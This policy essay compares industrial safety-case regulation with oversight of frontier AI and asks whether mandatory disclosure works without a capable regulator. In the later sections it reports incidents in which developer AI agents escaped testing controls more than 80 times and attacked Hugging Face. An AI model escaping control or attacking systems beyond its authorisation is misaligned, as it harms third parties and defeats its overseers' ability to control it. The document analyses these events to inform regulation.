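Cullen's 1990 report made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. In 1991, responsibility for offshore safety moved to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no role in promoting oil production. The Executive set up a new offshore division. Regulations in 1992 required the operator of every installation to submit a safety case. From November 1995, an operator could not lawfully run an existing platform unless the Executive had accepted the platform's safety case.

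Specialists in fields such as fire, structures and drilling assessed the cases, and inspectors then went offshore to check whether the platforms matched their documents. By around 2010, the division had roughly a hundred inspectors for about 300 installations. It still struggled to match oil company salaries.

No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened on a British installation since. But between 2004 and 2007 the Executive inspected nearly 100 installations, all with accepted safety cases, and found widespread poor maintenance of safety-critical equipment. The safety cases had not prevented these problems, which is a good reason for a regulator to carry out inspections as well as read documents.

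### The Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon

In the United States, the Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and regulated their safety. In 1991 it proposed requiring companies to adopt systems for managing safety as a whole. The industry objected, and the systems remained voluntary until after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

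An Interior Department board reported in 2010 that the agency had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. Almost half of the inspectors surveyed thought they had not received enough training. The agency also struggled to hire engineers on government pay. In 2012 Congress let its successor pay some specialists up to 25% more, which suggests lawmakers agreed that low pay was part of the problem.

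The agency's reviews of documents were just as weak. BP's plan for responding to an oil spill in the Gulf listed walruses among the animals to protect, although walruses live in the Arctic. Other companies had submitted plans with much of the same text, and some named as a contact a wildlife expert who had died years earlier. The agency approved these plans. A reviewer with the time and inclination to read BP's plan could have noticed the walrus error without special access or legal power.

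On 16 April 2010, BP asked the agency to approve its procedure for temporarily closing the Macondo well, and the agency did so the same day. The agency's rules did not require the pressure test that was the crew's main check on whether the well was sealed, and gave no guidance on how to carry one out. On 20 April, the crew misread that test. The well blew out, and the explosion and fire on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people. Nearly five million barrels of oil escaped.

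The agency had also failed to stay independent of industry. In reports published in 2008 and in the month after the disaster, the Interior Department's inspector general found that staff had accepted gifts from companies they dealt with. The department then broke up the agency, separating safety regulation from leasing and revenue collection, much as Britain had separated it from oil promotion two decades earlier.

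The presidential commission on the spill reported that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate per hour worked of those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission also noted that the United States reported unusually few injuries for its number of deaths. Injuries were probably under-reported, since deaths are much harder to leave out of the figures.

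These figures fit the view that capable regulators save lives, but they can't prove it. Britain changed its law, its regulator and its inspections at almost the same time, while a shocked industry also changed its practices, so nobody can separate the effects. The inspector ratios are not directly comparable either, because many of the Gulf's 3,000 facilities were small and had no permanent crew. Weather, transport and the age of equipment also differed. Disasters are so rare that one more or one fewer in twenty years could easily be chance.

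Examples from Norway and Australia suggest that the regulator matters at least as much as the safety case, though two examples are thin evidence. Norway does not require operators to get a British-style safety case approved, but it has a respected specialist regulator and a good safety record. Australia did require safety cases in 2009, when the Montara well off its north-west coast blew out and leaked for more than ten weeks. A different authority, in the Northern Territory, oversaw the well's integrity, and the official inquiry criticised its approach as minimal.

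### Whether a country can adopt the document first

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied many industrial disasters, included a competent and independent regulator among the five basic features of a safety case regime in his 2012 paper *Explaining "Safety Case"*. The other four were a framework for managing hazards, a duty to make the case to the regulator, the involvement of workers, and a general duty on the operator to keep risks down. On this view, a law that only requires companies to write safety cases does not create a safety case regime.

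Saying that the regime depends on a competent regulator is a useful warning to lawmakers, but it makes the regime harder to test. Supporters could blame any failure on an incompetent regulator and count every success in the regime's favour. To avoid this, someone would have to define competence in advance, for example by staff numbers, qualifications and how often reviews lead to changes.

In August 2012 a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A vapour cloud engulfed 19 employees, who all escaped before it caught fire or soon after, and about 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment. The Chemical Safety Board examined the regulator's role and found that the state unit responsible for safety at such sites had seven inspectors for more than 1,600 of them, and that hardly any of the inspectors had a technical background in refining. In the six years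 before the fire, the unit had carried out three planned inspections of the refinery, which took 150 hours in total and led to no citations.

The board's staff drafted a report recommending that California adopt safety cases for refineries. They argued that existing rules let companies do the required paperwork without reducing risk, and that a regulator with skilled staff should be able to reject an inadequate case. In January 2014 the board voted 2–1 not to adopt the draft and to study the matter further.

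The two sides agreed on more than the vote suggests. Supporters knew that the plan needed a much stronger inspectorate and hoped the reform would create one. Sceptics doubted that American agencies would get the necessary people and money, and wanted better evidence that a British model would work under American law. They also feared losing enforceable rules in exchange for a process the state could not supervise, which was reasonable given that there were only seven inspectors.

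California then charged refineries a fee to pay for more inspectors. In 2017 it adopted stricter refinery rules that borrowed some ideas from safety cases, such as requiring companies to look for safer designs before relying on alarms and procedures. It did not take on the most demanding form of review, in which refineries would have to wait for the state to accept a safety case. The state therefore started by strengthening its refinery inspectorate, whereas with AI it started by imposing a reporting duty.

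### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated review

A regulator can have experts and legal power and still leave the most important judgements to the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf, because it could never employ enough engineers to check everything. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 employees, overseen by a few dozen FAA staff. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for certifying the 737 MAX.

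The Boeing 737 MAX included new software, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing originally limited each movement of the tail surface to 0.6 degrees but later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Important FAA engineers had assessed the weaker version and did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

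A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that Boeing had withheld a crucial test result from the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated by mistake, and Boeing had classed a delay that long as potentially catastrophic. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who checked designs for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. They were supposed to represent the regulator, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

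Delegation explains only part of the failure. After the first crash, the FAA had the expertise and access it needed to judge the risk. Its analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency had the power to ground the 737 MAX but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the fleet only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

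Aviation became very safe during decades of delegation, so delegation can work when the regulator keeps control of anything new or dangerous and learns of every important change. AI regulation relies on delegation even more. The developer chooses, runs and interprets the tests, and the regulator usually receives a summary. If Larkfield gave Heron better hacking tools after the tests, and the regulator learned of it only from the next model report, the regulator would be in much the same position as the FAA's engineers.

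### The authorities that receive AI reports or test models

The table gives the resources each body devotes to frontier AI. It marks the figures that are proposals or more than a year old.

| Authority | Staff | Budget | Technical posts | Access | Powers over models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California: Cal OES** | 2 posts (proposed) | $618,000 a year (proposed) | Not public | What developers file | None |
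| **California: Department of Justice** | 8 posts (proposed) | $2.2 million in the first year (proposed) | Not public | Evidence in a case | Can sue for breaches of SB 53 |
| **New York: Department of Financial Services office** | Not public | Companies share the cost; amount not public | Not public | What developers file | None; can make disclosure rules and fine some breaches |
| **Illinois: Emergency Management Agency** | Not public | Companies share the cost; amount not public | Not public | What developers file, and redacted audits | None; can fine some breaches |
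| **EU: AI Office** | 36 to over 40 in the safety unit; 71 in two enforcement units | Not public for these units | Most of the safety unit | Can require documents and model access | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
| **UK: AI Security Institute** | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | About £66 million a year (2025) | More than 100 (2025) | By agreement | None |
| **US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation** | Not public | Up to $10 million (2024) | Not public | By agreement | None |

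**California.** Cal OES had a proposed budget of $3 billion and 1,914 posts for 2026–27, so the two posts for SB 53 would be about 0.1% of its staff. The same proposal included three posts to help local governments plan for pets in evacuations. When the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee considered the proposals in March 2026, its staff recommended leaving the decision open. They also noted that late amendments to SB 53 had kept the office's costs out of the estimates made during the legislative process.

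Two people may have enough time for what SB 53 requires. If eight large developers each send a summary of internal-use risks every quarter, the office receives 32 a year. Two full-time reviewers could spend 100 hours on each, which is a lot for a short document. But the proposal says the money is for setting up the channels that receive the reports. Reviewers who found a problem also could not demand the assessment behind the summary, so more staff would have little to do without access and power.

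The office cannot easily get outside help either. The statute, as published by CounselStack, requires it to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before passing a report to another part of government. That caution is sensible, but it means few people outside the office are likely to see the full text.

The state's Department of Justice would get four times as many staff positions as Cal OES, but its lawyers would still depend on employees, journalists or the two people at Cal OES to alert them to possible violations.

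The offices in New York and Illinois have not yet started receiving reports, so nobody can judge their work. New York has put its office in a department that already examines banks and insurers, and Illinois has chosen an agency that also monitors nuclear plants. Staff at both agencies may therefore know how to question a powerful company about risk, but testing an AI model is a different skill. The number of people each office hires with that skill will matter more than the agency it belongs to.

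Counts of the EU AI Office's staff differ. *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people in July. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) gives a combined total of 71 people for the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

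Thirty-six people work about 57,600 hours a year, three times the illustrative load of 19,200. If they spent half that time reviewing model reports, they could handle 48 at 533 hours each, but not at 1,000. The other half would have to cover the office's own tests, incident reports, guidance and negotiations with companies. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. It also notes that the pool of outside evaluators able to assess frontier models is even smaller than the office's own team.

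The EU AI Office was slow to fill senior posts. Its AI safety unit had no head from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, according to Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025). The Code of Practice appeared while the post was vacant. By August 2026 the office also had a chief scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and a panel of 60 independent experts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has attracted some respected researchers despite its difficulty hiring.

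The office's experience before August 2026 shows why access has to be a legal right. The Next Web reports that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. According to Bot Mutiny, Virkkunen later said that the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. These are sensible subjects, but the public cannot yet tell how good the answers are or how well the office judges them.

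Information does not always reach the people who need it within the EU either. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". A Commission official said that the company had told the Commission before disclosing the attack publicly. Both accounts can be true if the Commission did not tell Parliament. In that case, members pressing for a stronger AI Office were missing the best evidence for one.

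The AI Office's independence deserves more attention. The European Commission says it both enforces the rules for general-purpose models and promotes AI in Europe, and the office has a unit for excellence in AI and robotics alongside the one for AI safety. Britain's Department of Energy and America's Minerals Management Service combined similar roles, which governments separated after disasters. The comparison is limited because the AI Office earns no royalties from AI companies and most of the developers it supervises are American. But it might find it harder to be strict with a leading European developer.

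**The UK AI Security Institute** probably has the most expertise and the least authority of all these bodies. It employs more technical people than the EU's whole AI safety unit. But the government has not introduced the binding rules for leading developers that Labour promised in 2024, as Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. A law passed in 2026 lets ministers regulate some aspects of AI safety, particularly illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it by October. If the institute's testers found that Heron could break into hospitals, they could tell Larkfield and ministers, but they could not delay the release.

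Companies may speak more openly to testers who cannot punish them, as pilots do to NASA. In aviation, though, another body can ground the aircraft, whereas no body in Britain can withdraw an AI model from use. After the incidents of summer 2026, the government announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. That team could help victims once an attack is under way.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also relies on developers' consent, and it has had little money compared with its British counterpart. For 2024, Congress allowed it up to $10 million. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business. When the department renamed the centre in 2025, it also asked the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Its staff may therefore have to find a serious flaw in an American model while also defending the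 model's developer against foreign regulators.

None of the seven bodies has all five parts of capacity. The AI Office comes closest and is mainly short of staff time. The British institute lacks power and guaranteed access, and Cal OES lacks almost everything except the reports.

California officials may soon have the power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. In November 2026, Governor Newsom recommended that the state gain this authority, set safety standards and require independent testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). An official with that power would have only hours to work out whether a developer's account of an escaped agent was true. Shutting the model down needlessly could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on it, while acting too late could let an attack spread. To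 make that decision well, the state would need to already have staff who knew the model and had a right to see its logs.

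## Does disclosure without a capable regulator produce only paperwork?

California requires frontier developers to file reports and has proposed two posts to receive them. Critics of disclosure laws can predict the result in four steps:

1. A good report costs a developer more than a thin one.
2. A developer will pay the extra cost only if someone can tell the two apart and will act on the difference.
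3. An under-resourced regulator can do neither.
4. Reports therefore drift towards the cheapest form that the authority accepts, and they may reassure people who ought to be worried.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that only the regulator can spot a thin report and impose consequences on the developer for it. Most of the disagreement is about that premise, but the stated premises are also open to doubt.

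### How well the premises hold up

Some improvements to a report cost almost nothing. Anthropic could have worded its survey of 16 employees more neutrally in an afternoon, but the fault came to light only when METR saw the questionnaire. A thin report may therefore result from carelessness rather than a wish to save money. The first premise is more plausible when better work might turn up bad news. If Larkfield spends another month trying to make Heron break into networks and succeeds, postponing the launch will cost far more than the testers' wages.

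Developers also have reasons to do careful work besides the risk of getting caught. An accident would hurt them, and many of their employees care about safety. Anthropic revised a risk report within three weeks of sharing it with METR, which had no power to fine it. But Anthropic had agreed to the review, and a law also has to work on companies that would have refused.

The third premise is too strong, because a small regulator doesn't have to read every report. Suppose two reviewers each work 1,600 hours a year and a report takes 533 hours to review, the time the outside review of DeepMind's safety case took. Together they can review six reports a year. If eight developers file 48 reports in total, and nobody knows in advance which six the reviewers will pick, each report has a one in eight chance of a thorough review. If the reviewers recognise a thin report four times out of five, such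 a report has a 10% chance of being caught. Tax authorities rely on the same principle. Spot checks fail, however, if the reviewers cannot obtain the material they need or act on what they find, and California's Office of Emergency Services has neither power.

The first year's evidence for the predicted drift is mixed. Published safety frameworks became fuller as legal deadlines approached, the opposite of what the argument predicts. But companies may need more than a year to learn how little an authority will accept. A better test would follow the same developers for several years and check whether their reports become more alike and give less detail about tests.

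Reports can create false assurance only if someone relies on them. The Nimrod's safety case was dangerous partly because it satisfied people who could have grounded the aircraft. No official has to approve an AI model before release, so few decisions currently depend on developers' reports. The danger would grow if a government began requiring approval without first hiring people able to refuse it.

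### When a good report pays

A formula makes the second premise easier to test. Let c be the extra cost of the good report, p the chance that someone detects a thin one and acts, F the fine, and L everything else the developer would lose, such as sales, time or a lawsuit. A developer that cares only about money writes the good report if

p × (F + L) > c

Suppose the good report costs Larkfield an extra $3 million and the chance of detecting a bad one is 10%. The good report is then less expensive on average only if the fine and other losses from detection exceed $30 million in total. If the fine is $1 million, the maximum per violation under SB 53, the other losses must exceed $29 million. The $3 million and 10% figures are illustrative.

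The table shows how large the other losses would have to be under different assumptions. The second fine is the maximum in an earlier version of SB 53.

| Chance of detection | With a $1 million fine | With a $10 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $299 million | $290 million |
| 10% | $29 million | $20 million |
| 20% | $14 million | $5 million |
| 50% | $5 million | None; the fine is enough |

Doubling the chance of detection from 10% to 20% lowers the required losses by $15 million, while raising the fine tenfold lowers them by only $9 million. If four reviewers could check twice as many reports as two, California could double the chance of detection by adding two reviewers, which would cost about $618,000 a year at its proposed $309,000 per post.

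The calculation favors SB 53, because a thin report may not break the law. If Larkfield publishes every required document, makes no misleading statement and follows its own vague framework, the fine is zero and the other losses must exceed the full $30 million.

On the other hand, $30 million is not much for a large developer. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so a scandal that cost it one day's sales would exceed that amount. But customers are much more likely to leave after a break-in than after someone points out that a report had a weak appendix.

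European fines change the result. If a thin report has a 10% chance of being detected, a €30 million fine creates an expected penalty of €3 million, which roughly equals the extra cost of the good report even if the company loses nothing else. That fine is only a twentieth of the maximum for a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion. This assumes that the AI Office can show that a thin report breaches the Act, and that it is willing to impose the fine.

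### Whether other readers can replace the regulator

If the regulator never acts, only other people and institutions can put pressure on developers. Defenders of disclosure think that may be enough, because courts, investors, journalists, employees, researchers and rival companies can all use what a developer publishes.

The best example so far is a complaint from the Midas Project, the watchdog that also made the first complaint under SB 53. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which the law requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself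 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. The Midas Project alleges that this broke the law. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

A small nonprofit found this discrepancy without special access by comparing OpenAI's promise with its system cards. It could do so because SB 53 had made the company publish a promise. The unstated premise is therefore false for at least one kind of fault, because an outsider can tell when a company has not done what it said it would.

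Critics of disclosure can use the same example. OpenAI told Forlini that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages severe risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations. OpenAI had used the older framework to rate Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level. According to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that had just led to the Hugging Face attack. Keeping one document for managing risk and another for satisfying the law is roughly what critics would expect of a company if disclosure produced only paperwork. Exposing the gap also does little by itself to penalize OpenAI, since only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's penalties.

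California keeps developers' quarterly summaries on internal use of their models confidential, so the regulator is the only outsider who can read them. If it lacks the capacity to use them, no other outsider can do so in its place. This matters because the public knows least about internal models, and an internal prototype drove the attack on Hugging Face.

**Investors** have money at stake, but they care about losses to the company, not to the public. James Hamilton's 1995 economics paper *Pollution as News* found that when the United States first published factories' emissions of toxic chemicals, in 1989, the companies listed lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. No regulator had to impose that penalty, but it is far below $29 million, even allowing for inflation. AI developers may be more exposed, particularly when they are trying to raise money. *The FTC is demanding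 Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a federal demand for testimony on the day it was pitching its planned share sale.

Only employees can tell outside authorities whether a report matches what happened. Assessments of their legal protection differ. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies, while Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, considers the protection relatively good. Both may be right, since the law gives real protection, but only to the small group of staff who assess or manage critical risks.

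Employees also have to believe that speaking up is safe. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* relays a report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. Whether or not the firings were justified, their former colleagues will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators. SB 53 protects employees who report to the authorities, so it may not help those who talk to independent evaluators.

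Rival developers have the expertise to recognise a weak argument in a competitor's report and a commercial reason to point it out. But a company that criticises a competitor's report invites criticism of its own, and all of them may prefer that the industry receive little scrutiny. Rivals are more likely to be useful by copying good practice from each other's reports than by exposing weak ones.

### The legal actions of 2026

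Courts and investigators can do more than embarrass a company. Three sets of authorities took action against AI developers in the autumn of 2026, so we can ask where their evidence came from.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its precautions. The title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. No report under SB 53 could have started the case, because officials had decided that none was due. Much of the detail was already public from Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR.

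According to the complaint, OpenAI told the California Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state learned this after opening an investigation, and it still knows little about most of those events. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is true, even a prosecutor with subpoena power could not get a full list of incidents from a developer in time to use it.

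A published document played some part in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. The state could therefore hold the company to what it had published. But OpenAI had adopted that framework voluntarily before SB 53 existed, so this can't be credited entirely to the law.

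The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts the 80 losses of control, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counts each of the roughly 17,600 separate actions that Headwaters Wire says the agents took against Hugging Face, the penalty would be $44 million per defendant, more than the $29 million in the example above. Developers cannot know which figure to plan for. The court has not yet tested the allegations.

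The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on 14 October as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026). Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Reports under SB 53 do not go to the FTC, although California may share them with the federal government. The FTC has not said what prompted each question. Still, if it had already had adequate incident reports, it would have had less need to start by asking for them.

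Europe comes closest to an example of reporting that works. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents early, and the AI Office then demanded more documents. By early December it was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations within the month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Early notice gave officials something to ask about, and the power to demand more documents meant the companies could not decide for themselves how much to disclose. The case may still fail because lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

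These cases are evidence against relying on courts to stand in for a regulator. Prosecutors and commissions arrived months after the damage, and they needed compulsory powers and specialised staff to make progress. Those powers and staff are parts of regulatory capacity, whichever office has them. The cases do not show that mandatory reporting is useless, because California's definition of an incident was so narrow that reporting was hardly tried there.

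### What studies of disclosure and inspection have found

Researchers have measured the effects of disclosure in other fields, where there are thousands of factories or water suppliers to compare instead of a handful of AI developers.

One of the most encouraging results comes from drinking water. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to send customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers serving 10,000 people or more have to mail it, while smaller ones can use less direct methods. In a 2008 paper, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared violations by 517 Massachusetts suppliers between 1990 and 2003. They estimated that the reporting requirement cut total violations by 30% to 44% at suppliers large enough to have to mail the report, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

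Nobody hired more inspectors to achieve this, so it is a strong counterexample to the claim that disclosure alone produces only paperwork. But the water reports had advantages that AI reports lack. Laboratories measured the contaminants by standard methods, the law already set limits, and state regulators could act against a supplier that exceeded them. Customers could read in the report whether their water met the legal limits, so they did not have to judge an argument. Larkfield's model report has no equivalent, because no law limits Heron's hacking ability.

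In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reviewed mandatory disclosures in areas such as lending, medicine and online contracts, and argued that they routinely fail. In their view, lawmakers like disclosure because it looks cheap and offends nobody, companies comply by issuing more text, and people neither read nor understand it. Each new disclosure also leaves less attention for the others. A study by Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

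This critique is about ordinary people facing unfamiliar choices, but AI reports have a different audience. A report that almost everyone ignores can still work if a watchdog group like the Midas Project reads it. The complaint about volume still applies, because expert readers are scarce and a longer report takes more of their time.

Later research has also cast doubt on a famous disclosure success. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and in 2003 Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the estimate with better data and found that it did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades came in, so illness fell afterwards even in nearby counties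 that had changed nothing.

AI developers mostly report on themselves, as do the factories in the American toxic emissions register. A 2006 study by Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors. The monitors did not always show the large reductions that factories reported. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the factories' figures also suggested that some were inaccurate. The paperwork argument predicts this kind of false assurance, and researchers could detect it only because the government had measured the air independently.

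Disclosure seems to have more effect when companies must publicise facts that an inspector has already established. From 2010, mine owners listed on American stock exchanges had to include safety citations in their financial reports, although these were already public. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared their mines with those of other owners and found that citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%.

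The American workplace safety agency also began issuing press releases about employers that received large penalties. The economist Matthew Johnson compared cases just above and below the cut-off for a release. He estimated in 2020 that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance at other workplaces as much as one press release did. Publicity seems to multiply the effect of an inspection. In both studies the publicity was based on inspectors' findings, so neither shows how well publicity works without them.

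Inspections do not work automatically either. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator on an experiment covering 960 industrial plants. The regulator inspected a randomly chosen group about twice as often as usual. In results published in 2018, those plants complied only slightly more, and pollution barely fell. The regulator had previously sent its inspectors to the plants it suspected most, some of which it might visit ten times a year, while half of all plants saw an inspector less than once a year. The researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. (A related trial in Gujarat, which changed how auditors were paid, had a much larger effect.)

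The Gujarat result suggests that counts of visits or staff are a poor measure of a regulator's capacity. Knowing where to look was worth more than extra inspections, and the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, so ordinary violators had little to fear from another visit. The result also weakens the case for reviewing AI reports purely at random. An office that knows which claims are doubtful would do better to choose most of its reviews and select a few at random, so that every developer faces some chance of review.

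Random inspections can work when inspectors have the authority to insist on changes. California's workplace safety agency picked some of its inspections at random in dangerous industries. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs.

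None of these studies involved AI, and most measured countable outcomes, such as injuries or contaminated samples. The water suppliers improved without more inspection, which contradicts the strongest version of the paperwork argument. The studies fit a weaker version well, in which disclosure works when readers can trust the facts and know what counts as bad. Frontier model reports currently give readers little basis for trusting the facts or judging which results are bad.

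### Whether writing a report helps even if nobody reads it

Many safety engineers think the main value of a report comes before a regulator sees it, when people have to write down why they believe a system is safe and discover that they don't know. The paperwork argument leaves out this benefit because it covers only what the developer communicates to the regulator. If the engineers are right, Larkfield could learn that nobody had tested Heron with free hacking tools even if no regulator ever read the finished document.

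Some evidence supports this. During the 1990s, more than a dozen American states required factories to study their own processes and plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals. In Massachusetts, a certified planner had to approve the plan, but the company did not have to carry it out. Bennear's 2007 study of about 31,000 plants nationwide found that those under planning laws reduced their toxic releases more than the others did. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because the plants had by then found the easy improvements or because planning had become routine. The plants reported their own releases, so the weakness that de Marchi and Hamilton found applies here too.

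Writing a good report also benefits the developer directly. If this benefit is added to the formula as B, the developer gains from writing a good report when p × (F + L) + B > c. If B is greater than c, this holds even when p is zero, and it is unclear why a law is necessary. The best answer is that managers underestimate B until someone makes them write a report. A second answer is that much of the benefit goes to the public, and the company has no commercial reason to count that share.

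The Nimrod is a counterexample, because the people who wrote its safety case expected only to confirm that the aircraft was safe. Writing a report makes people examine risks more carefully if they are willing to be surprised, and expecting hard questions from outside helps make them willing. If so, p also affects B, because a capable regulator improves even the reports it doesn't read.

The content of the required disclosure also matters. The EU Code calls for developers to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, which they cannot do without thinking about that risk. Developers can meet SB 53's requirement to describe "whether and how" they assess risk by copying out their existing procedures. The argument from discipline therefore supports the European duty much better than the Californian one.

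### Whether mandates have to come first

Supporters of California's approach accept that the state lacks capacity but, unlike the critics, favor requiring disclosure first, because waiting for a capable regulator might mean waiting indefinitely. They think officials learn to read reports by receiving them, few people will train as reviewers until there is something to review, and no legislature will pay for an office with no work. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step".

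Events in California partly support this. The state's law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, which soon led to calls for a stronger law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed Wiener's broader bill two years earlier (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). According to Moses, Governor Newsom told state agencies on 18 September to draw up recommendations within two months on independent verification, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting.

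Because the law set a definite threshold, everyone could point to a specific shortcoming, and the state responded faster than legislatures usually do. But officials learned about the gap from an attack that made headlines. Supporters argue that regulators should build capacity by learning from filings, but nobody has shown that these officials learned anything from them.

Examples from elsewhere suggest that either mandates or regulatory capacity can come first. Britain built the AI Security Institute's expertise without a mandate, although only a law can give it guaranteed access and power. The EU imposed duties a year before it could enforce them, and hired staff during that year and afterwards. California's refinery regulator had duties and plenty of work for years, but got money for more inspectors only after a fire.

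Supporters are probably right that waiting would have been worse, because a state with no reporting law would have had even less to build on in September. Their argument is much stronger when the same law also provides for the regulator's capacity, either by charging a fee, as in New York and Illinois, or by setting a date by which an authority must be able to carry out reviews.

### The cost of reporting

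Reporting has a small direct cost for the companies concerned, although some opponents of these laws object that it adds cost without improving safety. The extra $3 million in the example is 0.6% of the yearly revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin, and developers below that level are exempt from most of those duties.

The time of a few specialists is harder to replace. The people who can explain Heron's hacking ability to four authorities, each with its own rules and deadlines, also test that ability and repair Heron's safeguards, so filling in forms takes them away from that work. In the study of American mines, the disclosure rule reduced injuries but also lowered labour productivity by about 0.9%.

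Reporting rules can also make documents worse, because a developer bound by its own framework has a reason to remove every precise promise from it. For example, if OpenAI had never promised the risk tiers it omitted, the Midas Project would have had nothing to complain about, and the public would have known less.

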